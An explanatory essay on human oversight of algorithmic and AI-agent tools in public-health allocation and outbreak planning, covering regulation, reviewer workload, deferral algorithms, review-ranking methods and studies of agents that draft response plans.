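In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, human health and safety or an individual's or entity's access to critical government services. An AI system that a federal agency used to divide vaccine among states and clinics would probably qualify, because states and clinics are entities. The agency would have to test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. The memorandum does not cover software that only follows human-written rules, such as the Tiberius population formula, and it does not bind the state health departments that chose where the doses went.

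The American exception also goes further than Europe's, because a waiver can remove the oversight requirement that Article 46 leaves in place. An agency's chief AI officer can waive required practices for a particular system after finding in writing that they would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency trying to ship doses by Friday could plausibly argue that human review was the impediment. It might be right if its reviewers would spoil more deliveries than they fixed, but it would need evidence of how they perform.

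Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). When a significant decision about someone is solely automated, the organisation must inform that person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) recounts that the UK data-protection regulator had already warned in 2020 that having a person "rubberstamp" a decision was not enough.

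If a British hospital ranked its staff for vaccination as Stanford did, and managers signed the list without reading it, each employee would have a good case for claiming those rights. The rules protect individuals whose personal data an organisation uses to make decisions about them, so a district that received too few doses would not have a good case.

### Can people do the job at all?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. Green objects that nearly all the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and remain prone to automation bias after training. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches correct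 three times as often as they were.

Green argues that the harm goes beyond missed errors, because legislators and the public accept systems they would otherwise reject when they are promised a human check. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it changes no sentences and has to be reliable in its own right if it does. By the same reasoning, a ministry that trusts its allocation software only because pharmacists will often correct it should repair the software or stop using it.

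Much of this evidence comes from courts and policing, where an official can rarely check a prediction on the spot, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. In allocation, a pharmacist can phone a clinic to ask whether its freezer works. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's call workers overrode many errors, and in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people improved on the AI when they were already better at the task. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too broad for allocation, though it does fit an official who sees only a clinic's name and a quantity.

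Rejecting a system because its reviewers are ineffective can also do harm, since the alternative may be worse. In the Sierra Leone trial, patients appear to have benefited whether or not anyone checked the suggestions carefully. That supports using the software, but it doesn't justify telling the public that pharmacists' approval makes it safe.

One reply to Green is to design the reviewer's role better. Green thinks some improvement is possible, and notes that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the suggestion can help. But an official with 600 deliveries has no time to do this for each one, so an agency could use the method only for some deliveries or for larger totals. Green also doubts that design can remove a basic contradiction. Agencies adopt software because it performs better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The contradiction is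 weaker where staff have facts that the software lacks.

Green proposes that agencies prove the oversight works before they deploy the system. A ministry could insert known errors into an old allocation list and have its reviewers work through it at their normal pace. It would have to count the correct suggestions they changed as well as the errors they caught. The test would also need to be fairly large, because if reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to describe their oversight arrangements before using most listed high-risk systems, but the description does not show whether those arrangements work.

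Green would then have the agency publish its evidence and its reasons for using the algorithm, and wait for public review and approval. This gives the decision to people who can reject the whole system, which an official reviewing a list cannot do. The process would be far too slow during an epidemic, so it would have to happen beforehand. Approval would also have to specify the conditions it covers, since software that is wrong 5% of the time in a quiet quarter may be wrong much more often in an outbreak. Public health seems far from this standard. CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* reports on a 2026 commentary in which two physicians, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, argue that agencies are adopting AI haphazardly and without adequate vetting.

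Individual reviewers remain necessary alongside institutional review, which can determine whether their job is workable. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied a US child-welfare agency for eight months, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. They concluded that algorithms can support caseworkers' discretion if the agency's processes also fully support that discretion. Those processes include resources and training, which caseworkers do not control.

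### Who answers for a bad allocation?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

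Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the companies had given them an unreliable system.

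Elish identifies a pattern from case studies, which don't measure how common it is. Blame does not always fall on the most junior person. General Perna, for instance, publicly took responsibility for the December 2020 vaccine shortfall.

The official with one minute per decision is especially exposed to blame. Suppose a clinic needs 200 courses of a medicine, the software suggests 50, and the official approves it. When patients go without, the official's name is on the order. The official may have been competent to spot the error and had the formal authority to stop it, but had time to check only one delivery in six properly and saw nothing in the list to suggest checking this one. Holding back every unchecked delivery would have left most places without supplies.

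Most of the responsibility therefore lies with whoever gave one person six people's work. If the developers knew that stockouts made the clinic's records misleading and did not warn anyone, they share that responsibility. So does a senior official who deployed the system without finding out whether one reviewer could catch its errors. A review of the approval log alone would miss all three, because the log records only the last person to act.

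The official still has some responsibility. If the clinic had called that morning to say that its stock was gone, or the software had flagged its missing records, one minute might have been enough. The official would also be at fault for certifying that all 600 suggestions had been checked, unless the form allowed no other answer. A form that separated the 100 checked deliveries from the 500 unchecked ones would make the signature accurate and show the agency head, before the trucks left, how much of the list nobody had reviewed.

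## How can a short-staffed team review suggestions well?

Once a form separates the 100 checked deliveries from the 500 unchecked ones, the agency head can ask why the official picked those 100. Review time is scarce, like the medicine, and some ways of dividing it prevent much more harm than others.

For each suggestion, let $p$ be the probability that it is wrong, $c$ the harm if the error goes through, $h$ the probability that a review would catch it, and $t$ the minutes the review takes. A review then prevents $p\,c\,h$ of harm on average. The official should start with the suggestions that have the highest

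$$\frac{p\,c\,h}{t}$$

and work down the list until the time runs out. Here are three invented suggestions, with harm measured in misplaced courses of medicine.

| Suggestion | $p$ | $c$ | $h$ | $t$ | Courses saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd quantity for a clinic with no phone | 40% | 50 | 50% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Hospital with a month-old stock report | 10% | 200 | 90% | 6 | 3.0 |
| Health post that reported no use at all | 30% | 20 | 90% | 2 | 2.7 |

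The clinic's quantity is the most likely to be wrong, but it comes last because checking it is slow and often settles nothing.

Suppose that, on the day with 600 suggestions and 30 errors, this ranking puts 20 of the errors among the first 100 suggestions. Checking those 100 in full could catch all 20, while checking a random 100 would catch about 5. If checkers caught only 80% of the errors they reviewed, the figures would be 16 and 4.

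The team can estimate $p$ roughly from past mistakes, using signs such as an old stock report, a recent stockout or a sudden jump in quantity. Setting $c$ involves a value choice. Counting courses puts large hospitals first, although a 50-course mistake could be a small health post's entire supply. For an input that feeds many suggestions, $c$ should include all of them, so checking a district's data upload may be the best use of the first six minutes of the day. The rule assumes that reviewers don't make correct suggestions worse. If they often do, the team should subtract that expected loss and leave alone any suggestion with a negative result.

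### Ranking in daily use

Some public-health analysts already work from a ranked list, though they review incoming data rather than allocations. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University receives 3 to 4 million data points a day, which its experts search for signs of a reporting fault or an outbreak. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods that examined each data series separately gave 14,000 to 20,000 points the same top priority. The group's newer software breaks these ties by comparing each point with the most extreme recent results across many regions. Experts have used it since April 2023 and report finding points worth investigating 9.1 times faster.

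That figure measures speed as reported by users. It doesn't show how many important points ranked too low for anyone to look at. *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (2023) explains that an analyst can modify Delphi's earlier tool when new types of irregularity appear. But someone has to notice the new type first, probably without help from the ranking.

A team can also lose the benefit of ranking by flagging too many people. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models services where software flags people who may need help, and more of those people ask for help than staff can see. If staff then choose among the requests at random, less urgent cases crowd out more urgent ones. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, commonly used alert thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best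 threshold achieved. The best threshold depended on staff capacity as well as the software's accuracy.

A longer review list can lead a short-staffed team to reach fewer errors. If the software flagged 300 of the 600 deliveries, including 27 of the 30 errors, that would sound safer than flagging 100 that included 20. But an official with time to check only 100 deliveries, taking them in order of arrival, would reach about 9 errors on the longer list and all 20 on the shorter one.

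### When the software is sure and wrong

Ranking fails if the errors look like the safest suggestions on the list. For example, all 30 might come from one district, where a clerk uploaded last year's stock figures under this week's date. The records look complete and recent, so every suggestion based on them gets a low $p$ and none is among the first 100. The official spends ten hours reviewing those 100 and finds no errors, though a random 100 would almost certainly have exposed the upload.

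Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured a similar problem in two small language models. They had each model answer every question 20 times and treated the share of matching answers as its confidence. On a set of medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Below full agreement, the score was almost useless for predicting accuracy. It was much more informative on two sets of mathematics problems, so a confidence score that works for one kind of case may fail on another.

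The official should therefore choose some of the suggestions to check at random. If 20 of the 100 checks go to suggestions drawn at random from outside the top 80, the official has about a 70% chance of checking at least one of the mislabelled district's 30 errors.

Random checks catch fewer errors on an ordinary day. If the last 20 places in the ranked hundred would have held 2 errors, 20 random checks in their place will find about half an error on average. The official therefore catches one or two fewer errors a day, but has a way to discover that the ranking has stopped working.

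### Software that learns what to hand over

Researchers call the automated version of this problem learning to defer. For each case, the software chooses whether to act on its own answer or hand the case to a person, and it uses the person's decisions to improve later choices. An allocation system that worked this way would be a form of review by exception.

Most early research ignored the reviewer's workload or assigned each review a fixed penalty. The software also typically learned in advance, from past cases, which cases to send to a reviewer, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). A new epidemic may offer few suitable past cases. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied a more realistic setting, in which posts wait in a queue for human moderators. The software gets the moderators' verdicts late,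 and only for the posts it sent to them.

Saketos and colleagues worked out the best rule for such a queue. If $a$ is the chance that the software's answer is right and $c_e$ is the cost of an error, the software should hand the case over when

$$c_e(1-a) > M(b).$$

Here $M(b)$ is the total burden of one more review when $b$ cases are already waiting. It includes the reviewer's effort and the delay to later cases, so sending another case for review requires a stronger reason when the queue is long.

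Their main experiments set a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.25 for a review. A new case arrived in every round, but reviewers could finish a case in only about a third of the rounds. By their formula, the best policy with these settings never sends a reviewer an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when no other cases are waiting. It would therefore accept the larger model's unanimous medical answers, although 21% of them were wrong. If the penalty for an error were five times as large, the limit would rise to 94%. When an agency that buys such software sets these penalties, it is choosing how many errors to accept, so it should know what limit they imply.

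The rule also lowers the standard for human review when the queue is longest. Once the queue is full, the software accepts every answer. That may be the best use of a few tired people, but officials and the public should be able to see that it is happening.

The software also has trouble learning when to request a review, because it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. One version in the experiments relied on its average accuracy so far. After a few lucky results at a certain confidence level, it could stop sending those cases for review, which left it with no data to correct the mistake. The researchers' algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence, so it keeps sending cases until it has enough reviews. A more aggressive variant had the lowest extra cost in all six tests. On the medical questions, a method that used the confidence score without correcting it had 20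 to 65 times as much extra cost.

This algorithm can also eventually stop requesting human reviews, because it treats accuracy at each confidence level as fixed. That accuracy will probably change in an epidemic, so staff would have to keep making random checks after the requests stop.

Its reviewers are also always right and never tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulated people whose accuracy rises, peaks and then declines. In one test, software that classified photographs was right 65% of the time. The simulated people peaked at 80% to 100% and fell as low as 40% to 50%, so after enough cases it was better to rely on the software. A method that tracked their workload beat four others however the work was split. No real person took part, and the researchers used fatigue curves of the same general shape for training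 and testing. Still, an official can apply the idea without workload-tracking software by checking the highest-ranked suggestions early in the day.

Two other papers deal with the effort needed to learn whom to ask. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that developers can train good deferral systems with far fewer expert answers. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* describes a method for learning who is good at which task without exceeding each person's long-run limits. A health department with enough reviewers to choose from could use something similar to send storage problems to its vaccine manager and odd consumption figures to a pharmacist.

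### What the Welsh dispatchers wanted to see

Having a person review a case does little good if they see only the software's answer. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-person team in Wales that decides which emergency calls need a specialist critical-care crew. A researcher spent more than 50 hours getting to know the work and then recorded 22 hours of it in detail. Nearly 2,000 calls arrive each day, and about 15 get a specialist crew. The staff open more than half of the calls to read the details. For fewer than 2%, they also get information from the scene, often by listening to the call or ringing an ambulance crew.

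When the researchers asked whether software could produce a list of suggested dispatches for staff to approve, the staff were reluctant. They said human oversight would be meaningful only if the person approving a dispatch had been able to review the information from the scene. At a minimum, the software would have to show its reasoning and evidence, including whether the evidence came from a patient, a paramedic or a bystander. They also expected to lose time questioning the software, whereas a colleague can explain a judgement in a few words.

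The team wanted help deciding which calls to open, so the researchers plan to put a simple score beside each call in the existing list, in effect ranking the calls to look at. In an earlier attempt, call-takers could flag calls for the team, but they flagged many that didn't need a specialist crew and missed many that did. The flags only added to the team's work, and the service eventually removed them.

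These are opinions about a system that did not exist, from staff at one unusual service outside an epidemic. The staff might have been wrong about what they needed. But the condition they set fits what happened in Allegheny County, where the call workers who resisted faulty scores had heard the calls themselves.

Review by exception looks weaker by this standard. Nobody has overseen the 500 suggestions that the software did not flag, even if an official's name is on the whole list. Human control over those consists of the ranking rule and the random checks. The flagged suggestions get meaningful review only if the official opens the records behind them, so the approval screen should show the last stock count, its date and who reported it.

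### If nobody answers in time

When both Welsh dispatchers were busy with other tasks, nobody watched the call list for periods ranging from a few minutes to over half an hour. If the software had acted on its suggestions after 15 minutes unless someone objected, some suggestions would have taken effect before anyone saw them. The time limit for objections should be longer than the longest likely gap in attention. If it isn't, the system should check whether anyone has opened the list and alert a second person if nobody has.

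The Welsh service has a safe default. If the specialist team does nothing, the patient may miss out on a specialist crew, but the ordinary ambulance service still deals with the call. Allocating supplies has no safe default unless someone designs one, because failing to review a suggestion either holds up supplies or lets errors through.

Which default is better depends on the suggestion. If $E$ is the harm from a wrong delivery and $D$ the harm from delaying a right one, holding an unanswered suggestion is better when

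$$p\,E > (1-p)\,D.$$

After ranked checks have removed 20 of the 30 errors, 10 remain among the 500 unchecked deliveries, so $p$ is 2%. Holding all 500 would make sense only if a wrong delivery did more than 49 times as much harm as a delay, so most should go out. For vaccine going to a clinic that has not confirmed its freezer works, $p$ might be 20%, and holding it would make sense if a wrong delivery did more than 4 times as much harm as a delay.

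A compromise is to send the smaller of the suggested quantity and the clinic's usual one, and hold back the difference until someone reviews the suggestion. This limits oversupply but undersupplies a clinic where an outbreak has just begun, so a team that uses this default should put sudden increases near the top of the review list.

Officials should also check actions they can't easily undo before those they can. They can reverse a transfer between two clinics in the same town the next day with another van trip, but a mistake in a delivery to an island will last two weeks if the boat goes only once a fortnight. If only 100 of the 600 deliveries were irreversible, the official could check all 100 before the deadline and review the others the next day, while the stock was still in the district store. The Welsh dispatchers similarly try to confirm key details before they send a crew, because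 a crew committed to one patient may be unavailable for the next.

This approach requires extra transport and a second day of work. A delivery also soon becomes irreversible, once the clinic has handed out the medicine. Delay can cause irreversible harm to a patient who needs treatment today.

### Rules agreed before the crisis

Officials can save review time by settling some questions in advance. Austin, Texas, did this in May 2020 with a staged alert system for COVID-19 restrictions. The system governed closures rather than supplies, but its history is useful because a real surge tested it.

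Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe the thresholds in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*. The city tracked the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions and moved between four stages, from blue to red, when the average crossed fixed thresholds. The designers used an optimiser to search for thresholds that would keep intensive care within its 331 available beds with 95% probability, at the lowest social cost. They assumed that each stage cost ten times as much per day as the one below it. In an analysis from October 2020, the best thresholds for yellow, orange and red were 10, 20 and 120 admissions.

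The designers compared these triggers with other governments' and researchers' rules in 300 simulated epidemics.

| Rule | Median days in the red stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's optimised triggers | 14 | 2.7% |
| Thresholds based on France's system | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard thresholds based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

The French-style rule did worse on both counts because it triggered restrictions late, and they then had to stay in place for longer. Austin's rule had an advantage because its designers had fitted it to the same model of the city.

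That October, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The designers recalculated and found that the orange and red stages should start earlier. The city feared that announcing the change immediately would undermine public trust, so it waited until admissions began to rise. It moved to red on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021. With the old triggers, the city would have acted later and might well have run out of beds.

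A rule agreed in advance needs updating. UT Austin's *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 staged alert system* lists a later version of the system, with five stages, the strictest starting at 50 admissions, and proposes adding case counts for the lowest two. The city's death rate by March 2021 was less than half the Texas average, but Austin differs from the rest of the state in many ways, and city officials co-wrote the paper.

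The trigger also gave the city no new powers. Days after the move to red, Austin and Travis County ordered restaurants to serve only takeaway late at night over the New Year weekend. The Texas Tribune's *Austin won’t be allowed to restrict dining-in at restaurants* (2021) reports that state lawyers argued the governor had barred local officials from setting stricter rules than the state's. The Texas Supreme Court blocked the orders without ruling on the merits, according to KUT's *Texas Supreme Court Blocks Austin And Travis County's Curfew On Dine-in Services* (2020).

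For medical supplies, a ministry could decide in advance who has priority when stock falls below half of what clinics request, or which deliveries to stop when a stock report is missing. With each such rule, reviewers can quickly look up what to do instead of deliberating for six minutes. The ministry would have to agree on the rule with anyone who could overrule it, and name the person who must update it when conditions change.

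### A second reviewer

Breast-cancer screening provides good evidence on when a second reviewer is worth the extra staff time. Most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every scan. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that this improves accuracy but strains services that are already short of radiologists. Even with two readers, Germany's programme detected only 70% to 72% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

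In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, software rated each scan's risk, then sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The trial measured a 44% reduction in readings compared with standard double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that covers the trial, reports results for 105,915 women: 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 with standard double reading, with no significant rise in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the software group, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

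The radiologists also saw the software's advice while they read, so the extra detections don't show that selective double reading alone finds more cancers. The trial does show that a service can drop most second readings without finding fewer cancers if the software identifies risk well, which an allocation system in a new outbreak may not do.

In the 600-delivery example, checking some deliveries twice leaves less time to check others. If each reviewer catches 75% of the errors they look at, checking the top 100 once would catch 15 of the 20 errors there. In the same hours, the team could check the top 50 twice. If those held 14 errors and the second reviewer worked independently, the team would catch about 13. Single checks catch slightly more errors here, so second reviews should go to the few deliveries where a mistake would do serious harm. The second reviewer should also decide before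 seeing the first one's answer, because otherwise they may simply agree with it.

### Extra people and a way to work without the software

Borrowed staff can help, but new reviewers may not know what a plausible quantity looks like, so they may be more useful answering the phone. If a helper takes on four hours of an expert's calls and meetings, the expert has time for 40 more checks. The Welsh service deals with inexperience by having its dispatch clinicians spend most of their shifts in field crews, so they know the work they are sending others to do. A health department could rotate district pharmacists through the review desk in quiet months and call them back in an emergency, though each rotation takes a pharmacist away from a district for a while.

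The team can test the plan with an exercise before anyone depends on it. They could rerun an old week's list with half the staff absent and one district's data missing, then count the errors that got through. These drills take staff time that the surveys suggest many departments don't have. They also can't fully reproduce an outbreak, because participants know that no patients are waiting.

The team also needs a way to allocate stock if the software fails or its data become useless. A printed table of population shares, adjusted for recent stockouts, could be enough. A working optimiser would usually do better, but a simple method can outperform a bad system, as splitting stock by population outperformed Sierra Leone's old spreadsheet.

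Officials should decide beforehand when to switch. For example, they could stop and investigate if 3 or more of the day's 20 random checks find errors. That would happen by chance on about 1% of normal days, and on about four days in five if a fifth of the unranked suggestions were wrong. But with the single mislabelled district, it would happen only about one day in ten, so the team should still trace every error to its source.

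### Measuring whether review works

A supervisor can measure how often a reviewer catches errors by adding known errors to the list. Software could alter two suggestions a day, record whether the reviewer corrects them, and restore the right quantities before anything ships. If the reviewer caught 28 of the 40 errors added over 20 working days, the detection rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 55% to 82%.

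The tests take about twelve minutes a day when the reviewer checks both, and failing to restore the right quantity afterwards could harm a clinic. The planted errors must also resemble real mistakes, because a reviewer who spots an order for 50,000 courses may still miss a wrong but believable order for 50. Altering finished suggestions tests only the reviewer. To test the ranking as well, the team has to corrupt the input records and rerun the whole system, which is safe only on a copy of the system.

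| Measure | How to get it | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Known test errors | Reviewers miss many, especially late in the day |
| Correct suggestions changed | A later check of a sample of overrides | Reviewers spoil more than they fix |
| Errors nobody reviewed | Random checks outside the top of the ranking | The rate rises from week to week |
| Evidence opened | A log of which records the reviewer viewed | Approvals without a look at the stock record |
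| Unanswered suggestions | A count of those that expired | Many take effect by default |

The team can use the random checks to estimate how many errors it misses. If it makes 400 checks over a month and finds 8 errors, about 2% of the unreviewed suggestions are wrong. With 500 unreviewed suggestions a day, about 10 errors get through daily, though the true figure could be from 5 to 20.

A team can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two of them check the same sample independently. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is $12 \times 10 / 8 = 15$. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for both to see, as when a clinic's records omit the patients it turned away.

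Supervisors are more likely to have the approval rate, because the software records it automatically. The rate can rise because the suggestions have improved or because reviewers have stopped checking them. Even a steady rate doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. Suppose three officials each approve 570 of the 600 suggestions and change the other 30, so each has an approval rate of 95%. The first changes exactly the 30 that were wrong. The second changes 30 that were right and misses every error. The third changes 30 at random, correcting one or two errors and introducing 28 or 29.

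## What changes when AI agents draft the response plan?

A supervisor who knows the right quantity for a delivery list can test a reviewer by planting a wrong one and seeing whether the reviewer corrects it. This test is harder to run on a response plan, which sets out who will investigate an outbreak, which areas to treat, what supplies to send and how soon. AI agents can now draft such plans in minutes. These agents are built on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate text in reply to instructions. An agent connects the model to tools, so it can search documents, run other software and use the results to choose its next step.

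An official can check a suggestion of 400 doses by comparing one number with the clinic's records. In a plan, a dozen actions can depend on one fact about the outbreak, and they will look sensible together even if that fact is wrong. The official has to check the fact, confirm that the guidance cited for each action exists and applies, and notice any action the plan leaves out.

Small error rates also add up across a plan. A plan with 13 tasks, each with an action, instructions, a responsible body and a time limit, has 52 entries. If each entry is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, the plan has a 41% chance of containing at least one error.

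### From a case report to a task list

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiPlanAgent*, describe an agent that researchers in Shanghai built with the city's disease-control centre. It works in five steps:

1. The language model reads an incoming report and picks the disease from a list of eight.
2. An ordinary program retrieves every official response action on file for that disease, with the conditions that trigger it.
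3. The model breaks the conditions into simple questions, such as whether there is a confirmed case, and answers them from the report.
4. It selects the actions that apply and writes a task list.
5. When staff report back on those tasks, it drafts the next list.

In one example, a 24-year-old student fell ill with dengue while visiting another province, but might have caught it at home. The agent's first plan had 13 tasks, including sending a district team within 2 hours, tracing the student's movements within 24 hours and sampling mosquitoes within 48 hours. Feedback from that round identified the student's dormitory and the company where the student interned as places at risk. Mosquito density at the company was above the safety threshold. The second plan therefore moved on to closer investigation, genetic tests and medical observation of the student's contacts.

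If the investigators had missed the internship, the next plan would have covered only the dormitory. Even if every task in it had been correct, infected mosquitoes could have kept biting people at the company.

### The missing review time

Mao and colleagues tested the agent with 25 public-health and emergency professionals on 16 outbreak scenarios, two for each disease. Three independent experts scored each plan by what share of the essential actions in national guidelines it included.

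| | Manual plan | Agent's first draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential actions included | 68.7% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Average time | 24.5 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The drop from 24.5 minutes to 1.5 is a 94% reduction, although the paper's conclusion gives 62%, which doesn't match its own figures. Timing stopped when the participant finalised the list, so the total includes any reading they did before then. But Mao and colleagues don't report review time separately, and a total of 1.5 minutes leaves little time for it. The revision also used simulated expert feedback, so the total excludes the time a real expert would need to read the draft and comment.

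The 1.5 minutes seems to cover only the revision. Adding the first draft brings the total to 3.3 minutes, a saving of about 21 minutes. A reviewer who spent 100 seconds on each of the 13 tasks would use up that saving. A manual plan also needs review, but its writer has already looked up the guidance and thought about each task.

The completeness score rewards long plans because it counts essential actions and deducts nothing for unnecessary ones. The agent's stored actions and the scoring checklist both came from official guidelines. A program that printed every stored action for the disease might have scored higher than the agent while giving officials a plan too long to carry out.

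The agent's plans were still more complete than the manual ones. If the guidelines required 20 actions, an average agent plan would omit three or four, and an average manual plan would omit about six. A reviewer could easily overlook these omissions in a well-organised list, but an ordinary program could find them by comparing the plan with the checklist.

It is also unclear which participants used the agent. Mao and colleagues say they randomly assigned participants to manual or assisted planning, but their breakdown by seniority counts all 25 as users of the agent. The agent has guidance for only eight diseases, so it would have nothing to retrieve for a new disease, when officials would most need help with a plan.

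### An agent that runs the epidemic model

Some agents also simulate the epidemic before making a recommendation. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) presents a set of controls for agents that use Epydemix, an open-source epidemic simulator. The agent first looks up the available models and the values they accept. It then writes the scenario in a short file, which the software rejects if a value is out of range. Tested code runs the simulation and saves the results with the settings that produced them. Finally, the agent reads a summary and writes its report.

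The researchers asked an agent to compare four strategies for responding to an invented respiratory virus spreading in Italy, with a limit of 55,000 hospital beds. They described the vaccination rates only in words such as "low" and "high", so the agent had to choose the numbers. These are the results of one run, with the number of vaccinations calculated from Italy's population of 59.4 million.

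| Strategy | Vaccinations per day at the start | Peak hospital beds | Days over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | 0 | 94,781 | 33 |
| Slow rollout | 59,400 | 81,309 | 29 |
| Rapid rollout | 594,000 | 3,183 | 0 |
| Moderate rollout, with fewer school and work contacts | 297,000 | 15,299 | 0 |

In its report, the agent advised investing in rollout speed first, if that was achievable. This follows from the results, so an official who checked only the calculations would find nothing wrong. But the rapid strategy depends on a vaccination rate that the agent picked itself. If the country could vaccinate only 100,000 people a day, the rollout would be much closer to the slow strategy, which overwhelms the hospitals for a month.

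In four runs with the same request, the agent made the same main modelling choices, including a sound method for deriving the transmission rate, but chose different vaccination rates, start dates and contact reductions. Two ministries making the same request could therefore get different peaks, each stated to the nearest bed. Gozzi and colleagues warn that such figures are more precise than the assumptions support.

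The researchers also ran 50 sessions on five other tasks, half with the controls and half with an agent working directly with the simulator's code. The controls made most tasks cheaper, but a study of 18 possible dates for closing schools cost 1.8 times as much with them because the agent stored the settings and results for each date separately. Without the controls, the agent kept the detailed results in only three of five runs. An agency should usually be willing to pay for the fuller record. The whole Italian study cost about $3 a run, far less than paying an epidemiologist to work out what an undocumented agent did.

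The comparison measured time, cost and consistency rather than correctness, for which Gozzi and colleagues say the field still needs agreed tests.

### A language model as mayor

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) went further and let a language model make the decisions. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, played the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week it received the case count and a few memories of earlier weeks, then set restrictions on business between 0% and 100%. A standard epidemic model calculated what happened next.

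In one version of the city, people took precautions only when the government imposed them. In the other, they also became more careful on their own initiative as cases rose. The researchers tried four kinds of mayor in each version and ran every combination ten times, with each run covering a simulated year.

| Mayor | Total cases compared with the basic mayor, no voluntary caution | Total cases, with voluntary caution |
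|---|---|---|
| Given a short text on how epidemics spread | About a third lower | About a third lower |
| Average of ten copies, without the text | About a third higher | Slightly higher |
| Average of ten copies, with the text | About half | About a third lower |

When given the text explaining that infections multiply, immunity slows them and restrictions reduce spread, the model restricted business earlier. The basic mayor may have been slow partly because its instructions were to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions. The results count infections but not the economic cost of closures, so fewer cases don't necessarily mean a better decision.

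These simulations show that a paragraph in the instructions can matter a great deal. A reviewer who sees only the proposed restrictions can't tell whether that paragraph was there, so reviewing a drafted plan should include reading the instructions behind it. The simulations are too simple to show how a model would govern a city, because the mayor had perfect case counts, accurate advice and no political opposition.

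Averaging ten copies did not correct the basic mayor's weakness. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest two explanations, and the more likely one seems to be that averaging made policy slower to change. The other is that one bad answer could distort the average, but if nine copies chose 50% and one chose 0%, the average would still be 45%. The averaged mayor's written reasons came from only one of the ten copies, so an official could read an argument for a 60% shutdown beside a decision to impose 35%.

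### Official advice and tight deadlines

The CDC's first *AI Strategy*, published in March 2026, includes a plan to "evaluate, pilot, and, where appropriate, deploy" agents. Rogers, in the CDC presentation *Considerations for GenAI Adoption*, counts 103 uses of AI, up from 50 in fiscal 2024. Almost 10% of the agency's AI uses in 2025 already involved agents, according to FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*. One agent searches and summarises literature, a task that commonly takes staff three to four hours.

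The CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* advises state and local agencies on using such research agents. It recommends them for clearly defined tasks with open sources, such as comparing policies or producing a first draft, when an expert can check the result. It advises against them in several situations that are common in an emergency:

- The task needs restricted or sensitive data, such as health records or surveillance databases.
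- It needs statistical precision, as in modelling an outbreak.
- It calls for legal, clinical or ethical judgment.
- There is too little time for verification and expert review.

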